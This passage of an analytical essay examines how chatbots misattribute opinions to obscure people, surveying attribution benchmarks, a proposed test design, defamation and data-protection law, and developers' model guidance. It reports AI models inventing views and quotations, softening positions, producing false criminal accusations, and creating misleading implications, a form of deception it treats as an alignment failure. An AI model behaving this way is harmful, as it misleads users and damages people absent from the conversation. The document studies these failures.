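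Berman and colleagues also asked models, without mentioning the author, to summarise the context in which a quotation was written. GPT-5.1 named nobody in 47 per cent of its answers about White men's quotations and 64 per cent of those about Black women's. They call this suppression. They do not argue that every answer should name the author, since the question did not ask for one, but the difference between the groups still affects who gets credit.

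Some of those omissions could have occurred because the model lacked the information, so the researchers repeated the request and supplied five quotations with their authors' names, including the quotation in question. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author in only about 4 per cent of cases, with little difference between the groups in the first dataset. Llama 4 Maverick failed in 15 per cent of cases for White men and 26 per cent for Black women. Retrieval therefore fixes most of the problem in some models but much less in others. Leaving out Halloway's name when the model has her interview would also be attribution drift.

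AttriBench tests whether a model can name the person behind a quotation, but the farmer has a name and wants to know what that person said. Because of the reversal curse, a model that does well in one direction may fail in the other. Collections of quotations usually print the words before the author, so AttriBench probably tests the easier direction. A model can also guess a quotation's author from its style or subject, as Berman and colleagues note, but it can't guess someone's exact words from their name.

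AttriBench also covers authors who are far better known than Halloway. Each had at least 1,000 Google results, and the typical author had about 100,000. Since accuracy is lower for less famous authors, a model would probably do much worse with someone who has only a few dozen results.

### When the position is right but the answer is not

An answer can give the correct position and still be unfaithful in other ways. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested this with political parties, which publish their positions in full. They took statements by seven German and eight Dutch parties from two official voting-advice websites for the 2025 national elections. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what each party thought of an issue, and supplied the party's statement as evidence. In other versions, they removed the statement, made it vague, or added a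 conflicting passage from another party.

Three smaller models marked every reply by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it added unsupported claims or softened the party's language. The overall score combines faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and appropriate confidence. It averaged 97 per cent for the German parties when the evidence was clear, 86 per cent when there was none, 85 per cent when it was vague and 80 per cent when it was contradictory.

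GPT-5.4 always abstained when the statement was missing. Claude and Qwen almost always said they had no evidence, but often then stated a position based on what they had learned in training. Claude's positions matched the party's real one 93 per cent of the time, and Qwen's 79 per cent. Peters and colleagues marked these answers down, though a test that scored only the position would have rewarded them.

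That may be too strict for a national party. The models were not told to use only the supplied text, and a voter may well want an answer that is right 93 per cent of the time. But if a model went beyond the text in the same way for a town councillor, it would give only his party's usual position on the bypass.

When the evidence was vague, the models pointed out its limits in only 61 per cent of replies and made an unsupported claim in 24 per cent. When the evidence about German parties was contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often chose whichever passage came first. A chatbot that found Halloway's interview and a later paper that was more favourable to credits could do the same, and its answer would then depend on the order of the search results.

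The models also weakened the parties' language, GPT-5.4 most of all. The effect was strongest for the far-right AfD, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A". So the name seems to cause part of the softening.

Strength was also the hardest quality to mark. Agreement among the three judges was 0.79 on whether a reply softened the original and at least 0.97 on the other questions about impartiality, where 1 is perfect agreement. No human checked their verdicts. The researchers had also used a language model to rewrite the statements before the test, which made the wording more intense, so some of the apparent softening may have brought replies closer to what the party wrote. A marker would need Halloway's own sentence, not a summary, to tell whether a model had softened her "shouldn't".

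### A test for views

There appears to be no published test of how faithfully models report the views of little-documented people, though a less prominent one may exist. *Polistemics* covers parties rather than individuals. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses named individuals, with Donald Trump's stance on abortion as an example, but it tests whether someone can alter a model to attribute a false stance to a person. The judge therefore has instructions to ignore whether the stance is true.

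The parts of a suitable test already exist. A tester would recruit perhaps 200 researchers, councillors and bloggers, each with few enough public texts for one person to read them all. Each participant would confirm that the collection of their texts was complete and, as in Monperrus's study, privately answer the test questions. The tester would not publish the names or answers, so that later models could not learn them.

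Some questions would be about topics the record covers, such as Halloway's view of farmland credits, and others about topics it doesn't, such as nuclear power. A few would be about topics it covers only in part, such as carbon markets in general. A good answer to these reports what she has said and declines to answer the rest.

For questions the record doesn't cover, the main result would be how often the model states a view. If it states a view on 60 of 100 such questions, and 40 of those views match the participants' private answers, all 60 are still hallucinations because the record doesn't support them. The private answers show only how often the guesses happened to be right.

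Such questions are harder to write than they may seem. Ravichander and colleagues asked models about meetings between people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, so they could be certain that no such meeting took place. Dates can't rule out an opinion in the same way, so the tester has to rely on the search and on the participant's memory.

For questions inside the record, the tester would mark four things separately:

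- Content: whether the answer gives the right position and reason, on the right subject.
- Strength: whether it is as firm as the original.
- Date: whether it states when the person expressed the view.
- Wording: whether any words in quotation marks match the source exactly.

Here is how four possible answers about Halloway and farmland credits would score:

| Answer | Content | Strength | Date | Wording |
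|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019 she said farmers shouldn't sell carbon credits, because nobody can measure what the soil holds. | Right | Right | Right | No quotation |
| She has some doubts about farmers selling credits, because soil carbon is hard to measure. | Right | Too weak | Missing | No quotation |
| In 2019 she said, "Carbon credits are a fraud on farmers." | Reason wrong | Too strong | Right | False |
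| She supports well-run credit schemes for farmers. | Wrong | Not marked | Missing | No quotation |

If the tester combined the four results into a single score, the second and third answers might score the same, even though the third attributes invented words to her. It would be better to publish the results side by side. Wrong answers and refusals also need separate counts, because a test that treats them the same rewards guessing.

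It would help to divide the marking as Peters and colleagues do. Their judges only describe a reply, for example by noting whether it goes beyond the supplied evidence, and a fixed rule then decides whether that counts as a failure in the given condition. A marker could likewise record that an answer states a view without knowing whether the person's record covers the question. Human markers should judge the strength of a view, since automatic judges agree least about it.

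The tester should also ask each question in several ways. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* recommends about ten paraphrases, because its classification of errors changed little beyond that number. The paper treats a fact as available to the model if any paraphrase produces the right answer. That rule would not work for a yes-or-no opinion, because a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in ten tries 99.9 per cent of the time. The rule is safer for Halloway's reason, which is much harder to guess.

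### The same question under another name

Unlike these scores, the swapped-name control shows whether a correct position came from information about the person or was inferred from her profession. The tester asks the same questions about an invented person with the same description, such as "Marit Hollander, a soil scientist", and marks the answers against Halloway's record.

Suppose a model's answers agree with the participants' recorded positions 68 per cent of the time under their real names and 66 per cent of the time under the matched names. The model's knowledge of these people then contributed only two percentage points, and the other 66 came from their descriptions and from luck. Reported alone, the 68 per cent figure would overstate what the model knows about them. A correlation across a person's answers can mislead in a similar way, as the research on digital twins showed.

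A difference of two points is also small enough to arise by chance. A tester who used separate questions for the real and matched names would need about 4,250 under each to be reasonably sure that the difference was not zero. Asking the same questions under both names requires far fewer, because most answers will be identical and cancel out. If the model is right only under the real name for 4 per cent of questions and only under the matched name for 2 per cent, about 570 pairs would be enough. The true number would be higher, because answers about the same person are not independent.

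The matched name has to suggest the same background as the real one. If "Berit Halloway" became "Maria Gonzalez", the answers might change because of what the model associates with Scandinavian and Spanish names. The tester would then mistake a stereotype for knowledge of the person. Using several matched names for each participant would reduce this risk, and would limit the effect on the results if one of the names belonged to a real person whom the model recognises.

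The description can spoil the comparison too. "A soil scientist who told a newspaper in 2019 that farmers shouldn't sell credits" contains the answer. Even "a soil scientist with three papers on measuring carbon in ploughed fields" might lead a model to recall Halloway under the wrong name. Her knowledge score would then be too low, because the model would do equally well under both names. A description that fits hundreds of people, such as "a soil scientist", avoids both problems.

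The desired result depends on whether the model has a document. Without one, its answers should change with the name. It should report Halloway's view if it has learned it, and decline to give one for Marit Hollander. When the tester supplies the interview and changes the name there too, the answer should stay the same apart from the name. Peters and colleagues used anonymous labels as a control of this second kind. If a model given the interview reports a firm objection from Marit Hollander but only mild concern from Berit Halloway, something it associates with Halloway's name has changed how it reports her view.

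## What the person named can lose, and what the law protects

If a chatbot tells the farmer that Halloway supports carbon markets, he may enrol his land in the kind of scheme she warned against. The answer also harms Halloway, but she will probably never find out, because only the farmer sees it. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, searched three databases of AI incidents and a set of legal complaints for cases where models had produced false information about people. They found very few, and in many of those someone had complained to a company or an authority. They believe many more go unreported.

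### What a false view can cost

A false accusation of a crime harms almost anyone, but the harm from being credited with a view one doesn't hold depends on who hears it. Most of Halloway's colleagues would think no less of her for favouring nuclear power, but a councillor in a town that is fighting a planned reactor could lose his seat over the same claim. A false report about carbon credits could harm Halloway more. Someone who read her 2019 interview and now hears that she supports the schemes may suspect that a broker is paying her. If a chatbot exaggerates her objection into a charge of fraud, a university that takes research money from brokers may ask her to explain herself.

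When a chatbot attributes a generic view to Halloway, she also loses recognition for holding an unusual one. A conference organiser who wanted a critic of farmland credits, and asked the chatbot what she thinks, would rule her out. She similarly loses recognition when an answer repeats her argument without naming her.

Halloway would also struggle to correct the record. Shambaugh could disown the quotations falsely attributed to him on a blog that people were already reading, but she has no such audience. To deny that she favours nuclear power, she would have to speak publicly about a subject she may have avoided on purpose.

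The documented losses so far come from false accusations. Ashley MacIsaac, for example, lost a concert because of one. Nobody appears to have documented a job lost over an opinion that a chatbot invented. Such losses may be rare, but they would also be hard to trace, because employers seldom explain why they left someone off a shortlist.

### Invented words in American law

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. Each US state has its own rules, within limits that the Supreme Court derives from the constitutional protection of free speech. The Court's leading case on invented quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives after putting forward his own theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of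 interviews with him and wrote a long article quoting him at length. Masson sued over six passages that did not match the tapes. Malcolm replied that she had taken notes of some unrecorded conversations.

One of the passages made Masson sound less convinced of a belief than he did on tape. He had ended a lecture by calling psychoanalysis sterile. In the article, he dismisses the remark as "totally gratuitous" and adds, "I don't know why I put it in." On the tape, he concedes that it was possibly a gratuitously offensive way to end, but he also says, "I really do believe psychoanalysis is entirely sterile."

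The Court held that a made-up quotation can damage a reputation in two ways. It can attribute a false fact to the speaker, for example by having an official admit to a conviction he doesn't have. It can also suggest "an attitude the speaker does not hold", even if nothing in the quotation is factually wrong. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the remark, Lennon could apparently have sued in California without anyone having to decide how popular the Beatles were. The Court added that people readily believe a discreditable statement when it seems to come from the person it discredits.

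The Court held that knowingly altering a quotation proves deliberate falsehood only if it makes "a material change in the meaning". It rejected Masson's argument that knowingly printing words he had not used, beyond corrections of grammar, was enough. It said a jury could find a material change in five of the six passages. The exception was a passage in which Malcolm quoted him as choosing his middle name because "it sounded better", whereas on the tape he said he "just liked it". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury eventually found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that the law required.

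This test is looser than attribution fidelity. "Growers ought not to trade in carbon certificates" is false as a direct quotation, but Halloway could not sue over it because it means much the same as what she said. "Carbon credits are a fraud on farmers" replaces her technical reason with an accusation, so a jury could find a material change in meaning.

The change must also be damaging. Under the California law that applied to Masson, a libel exposes a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule, leads others to avoid her, or tends to injure her in her occupation. Attributing a generic view to a soil scientist will seldom meet this test, because few people would avoid her for agreeing with most of her field. An argument based on injury to her occupation is more likely to succeed. The quotation invented for Mark Sableman misstated the law in which he specialises, and a claim that Halloway considers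 soil sampling pointless could harm her in the same way.

### Private people and public figures

A false description of someone's politics can also be defamatory. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered a claim by Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth shot dead by a policeman. *American Opinion*, a magazine that published the views of the anti-communist John Birch Society, portrayed him as an architect of a plot to frame the officer and called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter". Its managing editor had made no effort to check. The Court remarked that such labels are "generally considered defamatory". A court would be less likely to consider a mild label such as "supporter of carbon markets" defamatory.

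Gertz's case mainly decided what a private person has to prove. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, it doesn't require spite. The Court held that states may let private people win by proving a lesser fault, such as negligence, but must require proof of some fault. It reasoned that private people have fewer opportunities to reply and have not chosen to expose themselves to the risk of defamation. But a private person who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. Halloway would find such injury hard to prove if she could not identify who had read the false answer.

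Halloway is a private person for most purposes. A company's lawyers might argue that her interview made her a public figure in the dispute over farmland credits, since the Court looks at a person's part in the particular controversy. But Gertz had attended an inquest and filed lawsuits without becoming a public figure, so one interview is unlikely to be enough. The councillor has less protection because he is a public official, however little anyone has written about him. He would probably have to prove actual malice to win a case over a false account of his position on the bypass.

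### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist named Riehl, falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, gives three reasons for the ruling, each sufficient to defeat the claim.

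The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not access the internet. According to the think tank AEI, it had also warned that it had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and within about 90 minutes he had found that it had done so again.

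Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but the judge said this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. As a public figure, he also needed to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert on the company's efforts to reduce errors. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not made the retraction request that punitive damages required.

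Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies might be liable. The farmer's position would differ from Riehl's because the farmer knows nothing about Halloway, has no court document to compare with the answer, and may see no warning that the model lacks information about her. A private person who could prove a loss would also have a better chance on the other two grounds.

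### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, so it can proceed to discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. She did not decide that Google had defamed him. She had to accept his allegations as true at this stage and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion to dismiss, that AI output can be defamatory.

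Two of the allegations show how low that threshold is. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A chatbot's account of its own audience or design may be another hallucination. Adams accepted only that both admissions might be true. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google acted with actual malice.

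His complaints to the company may prove more useful. He alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. It would be evidence of actual malice if the right employees learned that a claim was false and let the AI repeat it. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the summary was probably false. Halloway could also notify a company if she discovered a false attribution, but a complaint about one invented opinion would not show that the company knew about the next.

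Both cases concern alleged facts. The 22 statements at issue in *Starbuck* include accusations of sexual assault and a claim that Starbuck shot a man, but none attributes an opinion to him. The closest is an accusation that he falsely claimed to have served in the military, which concerns something he supposedly said. Two other outputs came closer to his beliefs, but neither is among the 22. Claims Journal (2026) mentions that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, allegedly linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Magnussen and Böhme list a false claim that he denied the Holocaust. That claim featured in an earlier lawsuit against Meta, which the parties settled in August 2025. Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* is therefore likely to establish how the rule in *Masson* about falsely attributed attitudes applies to chatbots.

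According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Microsoft's Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The educator sued, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so this case will probably give no guidance either.

An American law known as Section 230 generally shields websites from liability for other people's content, including defamatory posts by users. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer conclude that this protection does not cover content generated by AI.

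### European rules on accuracy and belief

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People can also demand correction or erasure. Halloway would not have to show that a falsely attributed view had damaged her reputation. Attributing a harmless, generic view to her could break the rule if she doesn't hold it, and so could writing "Halloway believes" on the basis of the 2019 interview if she has since changed her mind.

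Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the data public. If opposing farmland credits counts as a political opinion, Halloway's interview probably meets the second exception for that opinion, but nothing she has published could meet it for an opinion on nuclear power.

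European courts have already considered a guess much like a generic view. Austria's postal company used social and demographic statistics to estimate which party individual residents favoured. One man took offence at the party it had assigned to him, and Austria's Supreme Court treated the estimate as protected political data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he could seek compensation for even slight distress, but had to prove he had suffered it. In a case about Meta the same year, the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

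These rulings suggest that Article 9 can cover a model's guess about a living person's politics, even a wrong one. But neither case involved a chatbot, and a court might treat a view on nuclear power as a technical judgement. If Halloway does favour nuclear power, a model that guesses so meets Article 5's accuracy requirement but may still break Article 9.

The best-known complaint about a chatbot alleges only inaccuracy. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed it in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb asked Norway's data-protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and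 suggested a fine.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that its testers could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Earlier messages could explain the correct details about his family, but outsiders cannot check this because the full chat history is not public. noyb replies that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off.

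The complaint argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model. But by June 2025, Ireland's regulator had taken the lead. Noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing.

### Warnings, checking and newer versions

AI companies often point to their warnings. In the Walters case, OpenAI told the court that a line below ChatGPT's text box had warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Its terms also required users to verify the output and take responsibility for anything they published. Walters replied by comparing the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

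The comparison is fair for a general warning, which appears under every answer and doesn't show which ones are wrong. The farmer would see the same line below Halloway's real view of farmland credits and an invented view of nuclear power. He may also ignore it. Magnussen and Böhme cite an experiment in which people tended to trust advice from an AI more than advice from experts. Warnings did help OpenAI against Walters, but those warnings were specific and the reader was unusually well informed. Goldman notes that if disclaimers were enough on their own, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. Adams postponed the question because she had no evidence of what Google's warning said or who had seen it.

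Asking users to check is reasonable when they have something to check against. Riehl could get a copy of the lawsuit, and the farmer could read Halloway's interview if the chatbot linked to it. But if Halloway has never expressed the view the chatbot attributes to her, the farmer will find nothing, and he cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the view or his search missed the source. OpenAI's terms divide responsibility between the company and its users, but Halloway never agreed to them and may not be a user.

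Companies also reply that newer versions have fixed the problem. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that Holmen's complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* partly supports this. When Neowin asked the same question, ChatGPT's answer mentioned several men named Arve Holmen and included a note that it was unclear whether they were the same person. Search helps less when the only relevant page is behind a paywall, as Halloway's interview may be.

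Google's version of this reply is weaker. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a spokesman as saying that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023". But according to Starbuck, all 22 statements in the lawsuit date from August to October 2025.

### Correcting a trained model

Correcting a model is harder than correcting a web page. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb represented a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person.

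Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, for removing or suppressing information in a trained model. Magnussen and Böhme point out that these methods do not replace it with correct information, and that it is hard to find everything that needs removing. When a model invents a view, there may be nothing to remove. If it infers Halloway's opinion from her profession, no false sentence about her caused the error. Erasing what the model has learned about her could even make its answers more generic.

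A company can still stop the output without changing the model. Microsoft's Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, and gave out his phone number and home address. Magnussen and Böhme report that a filter then stopped Copilot from using his name. They call such filters a quick fix that companies may choose in the hope of evading accountability. A journalist whom a chatbot cannot name may lose readers and job offers, and still has no say in how the system represents him.

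A filter on Halloway's name would block an invented claim about her view of nuclear power, but it would also hide her real objection to farmland credits. If it matched only the name, it would block answers about the carbon broker Berit Halloway too. A narrower filter could target one false claim, though the model might rephrase that claim or invent another.

A company could also keep a correction outside the model and add it to the prompt whenever someone asks about Halloway. Models make far fewer errors when the prompt includes the relevant text, so the difficulty of changing the weights is a poor excuse for leaving a known error in place. The company would first have to check that the correction came from the right Berit Halloway.

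## What a model should answer

A company has nothing to correct if its chatbot never attributes the invented view to Halloway in the first place. The argument for holding back has five premises:

1. A statement that a named person holds a view implies that the speaker has evidence about that person.
2. If nobody has recorded her view, a model can draw only on what is typical of her group.
3. Users usually cannot tell whether a claim about her comes from evidence about her or from her group.
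4. When the claim is wrong, some of the cost falls on her, although she took no part in the conversation.
5. Nobody should imply that they have evidence they lack when the listener cannot notice and a third person may suffer for it.

The model should therefore not attribute the view to her. It may describe the group if it makes clear that it is describing only the group.

Most people already accept the final premise, the moral one, for journalists and for anyone writing a reference. The objections concern the other premises and how much a model should decline to say.

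### What an attribution implies

Someone who says "Halloway favours nuclear power, but I have no idea what she thinks" seems to take back the claim halfway through. The same person could say "Most soil scientists favour nuclear power, but I have no idea what Halloway thinks" without seeming to contradict themselves, because the first half is about soil scientists in general.

Group membership can, however, be evidence of a person's views when the group requires or expresses them, because joining is part of the person's own record. A Catholic bishop almost certainly believes in God, and a member of an anti-nuclear campaign almost certainly opposes nuclear power. Halloway's case is different because being a soil scientist doesn't require or express a view on nuclear power. The councillor's party membership falls somewhere in between. He chose the party, and its manifesto may mention the bypass,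 but parties often tolerate local dissent. A model can state the party's position and his membership, and add that it has found no statement about the bypass from him.

The model still needs evidence about Halloway to say what Halloway believes, even when a very large majority of soil scientists share a view. If 95 per cent of them favoured nuclear power, the model could give the farmer that figure.

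### When a guess is welcome

People often guess one another's opinions, and a guess that is right 70 per cent of the time is useful to a campaigner deciding whom to telephone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that models are guessing when they state falsehoods, like a pupil in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but he never wrote "John Smith" when asked who had negotiated a land purchase. He estimates that one person in 10,000 has that name, so the answer had a tiny chance of earning a point, but he would have been embarrassed to write it. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and training rewards its lucky guesses over trillions of tokens.

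Alexander explains why models guess but doesn't recommend it. He regards the gap between what training rewards and what users need as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. His comparison also shows why the farmer is worse off than a teacher. A teacher who reads that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin knows the right answer and crosses out the wrong one, but the farmer has nothing to check Halloway's supposed view against. Alexander's parody of a bluffed exam essay cites a "historian John Smith" and his book on the cotton gin, and readers get the joke because they can see that the historian is made up.

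A guess is therefore acceptable when the user knows that it is a guess and what it is based on. The argument for restraint applies to an unqualified claim such as "she favours nuclear power", not to an honest answer to "what would you bet?" Unmarked guesses also make a model's real knowledge less useful. A reader of Astral Codex Ten concluded that people quickly learn not to ask someone who answers every question whether or not he knows the answer.

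Yona and colleagues want models to hedge when they are unsure, and they compare a trustworthy model to a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses. The comparison suits a half-remembered fact, such as "I think she has criticised farmland credits, but I'm not certain", which is a hypothesis about Halloway. "She probably favours nuclear power", inferred from her job, is more like a diagnosis based only on a patient's age and occupation. The guess may be sensible, but the user would want to know that it is based on her job and not on anything she has said or done.

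### Warnings that get lost

A user may skip a warning or forget it. The farmer could read "this is only a guess" and still tell a neighbour that Halloway is in favour. A newsletter could copy the sentence about her without the warning that followed. Benj Edwards similarly lost track of a source when he mistakenly published a ChatGPT paraphrase from his notes as Scott Shambaugh's words.

This objection to labelled guesses is a good one, and it strengthens the case for restraint. It also suggests that each sentence in a reply should stay true if someone copies it alone. "Halloway probably favours nuclear power. I am guessing from her profession" fails because someone can copy the first sentence without the second. "I found nothing Halloway has said about nuclear power. Most soil scientists favour it" is better because each sentence is true on its own, assuming a survey supports the claim about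 soil scientists.

Both sentences are necessary, because a true statement can mislead by what it implies. If the farmer asks what Halloway thinks and the model replies only "Most soil scientists favour nuclear power", he will reasonably take this as an answer about her. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error pragmatic distortion, as distinct from fabrication (making up something false) and omission (leaving out something relevant). The paper counts an output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs, even if the model has no aim in producing it. Developers' tests are unlikely to catch the reply about soil scientists. Of the 50 benchmarks the paper surveyed, all tested for fabrication and nine for omission. Only three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it a main focus.

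### The cost of saying nothing

Refusals do the most harm to people such as local historians and voters comparing council candidates, who are interested in obscure figures and have the fewest other places to look. If chatbots talk freely about famous experts and decline to discuss the rest, a conference organiser who uses them will keep hearing the same few names and won't learn of Halloway's objection to farmland credits. Yona and colleagues also warn that training a model to refuse questions about rare subjects often makes it evasive about well-known ones.

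These are strong reasons against refusing to discuss Halloway, but weak reasons to invent a view for her. An invented view erases her more than "I don't know" does, because it attributes her profession's majority view to her and gives the farmer no reason to look for the interview.

When a model has learned something about a little-known person but cannot be sure of it, it should give a hedged answer instead of refusing, because the information may be true.

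### When the view is accurate

A different problem, which the argument for restraint does not cover, arises when the evidence exists and the model reports it correctly. Suppose that Halloway once signed a petition about abortion, wrote to a student newspaper about a war, and left a comment under a church's announcement. All three are public. A chatbot with search could put them on one page within a minute, with a source for every line and perfect attribution fidelity. Until then, the effort needed to find them had protected her. Few people who write to a student newspaper expect a stranger to read the letter 20 years later next to a record of their religion.

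For some people and subjects, it is fine to collect someone's public statements, because they are already public and journalists have always collected them. Voters should be able to see everything a councillor has said about the bypass, even if he would prefer them not to. Halloway gave a newspaper her opinion of farmland credits, a subject in her own field, as advice to farmers, so the farmer is one of the people she was addressing.

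Her religion has no bearing on his decision, so a model should leave it out even if it finds the comment. The councillor's faith is also irrelevant to most questions about him, unless he campaigned on it. A request for everything a private person believes about politics and religion is harder to justify, particularly if the user mentions that the person is a tenant, a job applicant or a former partner. The model should decline to compile that profile or to fill it with guesses. European law also gives special protection to political opinions and religious beliefs.

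The wording of a refusal can reveal that a record exists. If a model replies "I found nothing" when there is no record and "I can't discuss that" when there is one, an employer can tell from the reply which is the case. The model should therefore decline before it searches and use the same words each time, such as "I don't put together profiles of private people's politics or religion."

Many requests will be less clear. Halloway's view of carbon credits is partly political, and users rarely explain why they are asking. A reasonable default is to answer a specific question about what a person said publicly in her work, and to become more cautious as the request widens from that subject to her life.

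### What developers have told their models

Anthropic once included an instruction about people like Halloway in Claude's system prompt, the text it places before every conversation. In a 2024 version, which a user reproduced in *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, Anthropic told Claude to end any reply about a "very obscure person, object, or topic" by reminding the user that it might hallucinate. Anthropic defined this as information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". The blogger lennxa, in *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, quotes a later wording that added very recent events, releases and research.

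Halloway's interview fits that definition almost exactly, but the instruction asked Claude only to warn after answering, so an invented view could still appear and a reader could copy it without the warning. Claude would also give the same warning after a correct account of the interview as after an invented one. The instruction depended on how obscure the subject was, so it might not have applied to the novelist with fifty interviews, whose view of nuclear power is unrecorded, like Halloway's.

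According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), changes to Claude's system prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the interface other companies use to build products on the model. A farming website that used Claude would therefore have needed its own instruction.

Willison points out that Anthropic's September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a new request for replies that are "focused, brief, and concise", in a passage that also covers disclaimers and caveats. A stock reminder at the end of a reply fits poorly with that request, and a model can say "I don't know her view" without one.

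The company's more general guidance is in Claude's constitution, which explains how the model should act and why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Under an approach based on character, the model largely has to use its own judgement in a case like Halloway's about what is honest and fair to someone who isn't present.

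OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and care bear directly on Halloway. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including truthfulness about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", and care as including attention to "the circumstances of those affected", which would cover people outside the conversation.

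In another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model might privately decide what someone "really" wants. It tells the model not to treat a prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about users, but a model should likewise not treat a prediction of what Halloway would say as a view she already holds.

An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and recommended expressing uncertainty as one remedy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision replaces that list of risks with broader categories, such as failures that originate with the model. The revision also puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when it explains what the strictest rules are for. This emphasis helps with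 the petition and the church comment, but an invented view of nuclear power exposes nothing private. OpenAI still commits, as it did in 2025, to safeguarding people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this protects the farmer, who is using the chatbot, but not Halloway.

None of these passages specifically addresses opinions or little-known people. A rule on the subject would also need a place in OpenAI's hierarchy. Users and developers cannot override root-level rules, which are at the top, but a user can switch off a user-level rule by asking. If a ban on unsupported attributions were a user-level rule, the person who asked for an invented expert quotation could waive it, even though Halloway would be the one harmed. A root-level ban would protect her better, but it would have to allow fiction and openly labelled predictions.

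OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to exercise judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

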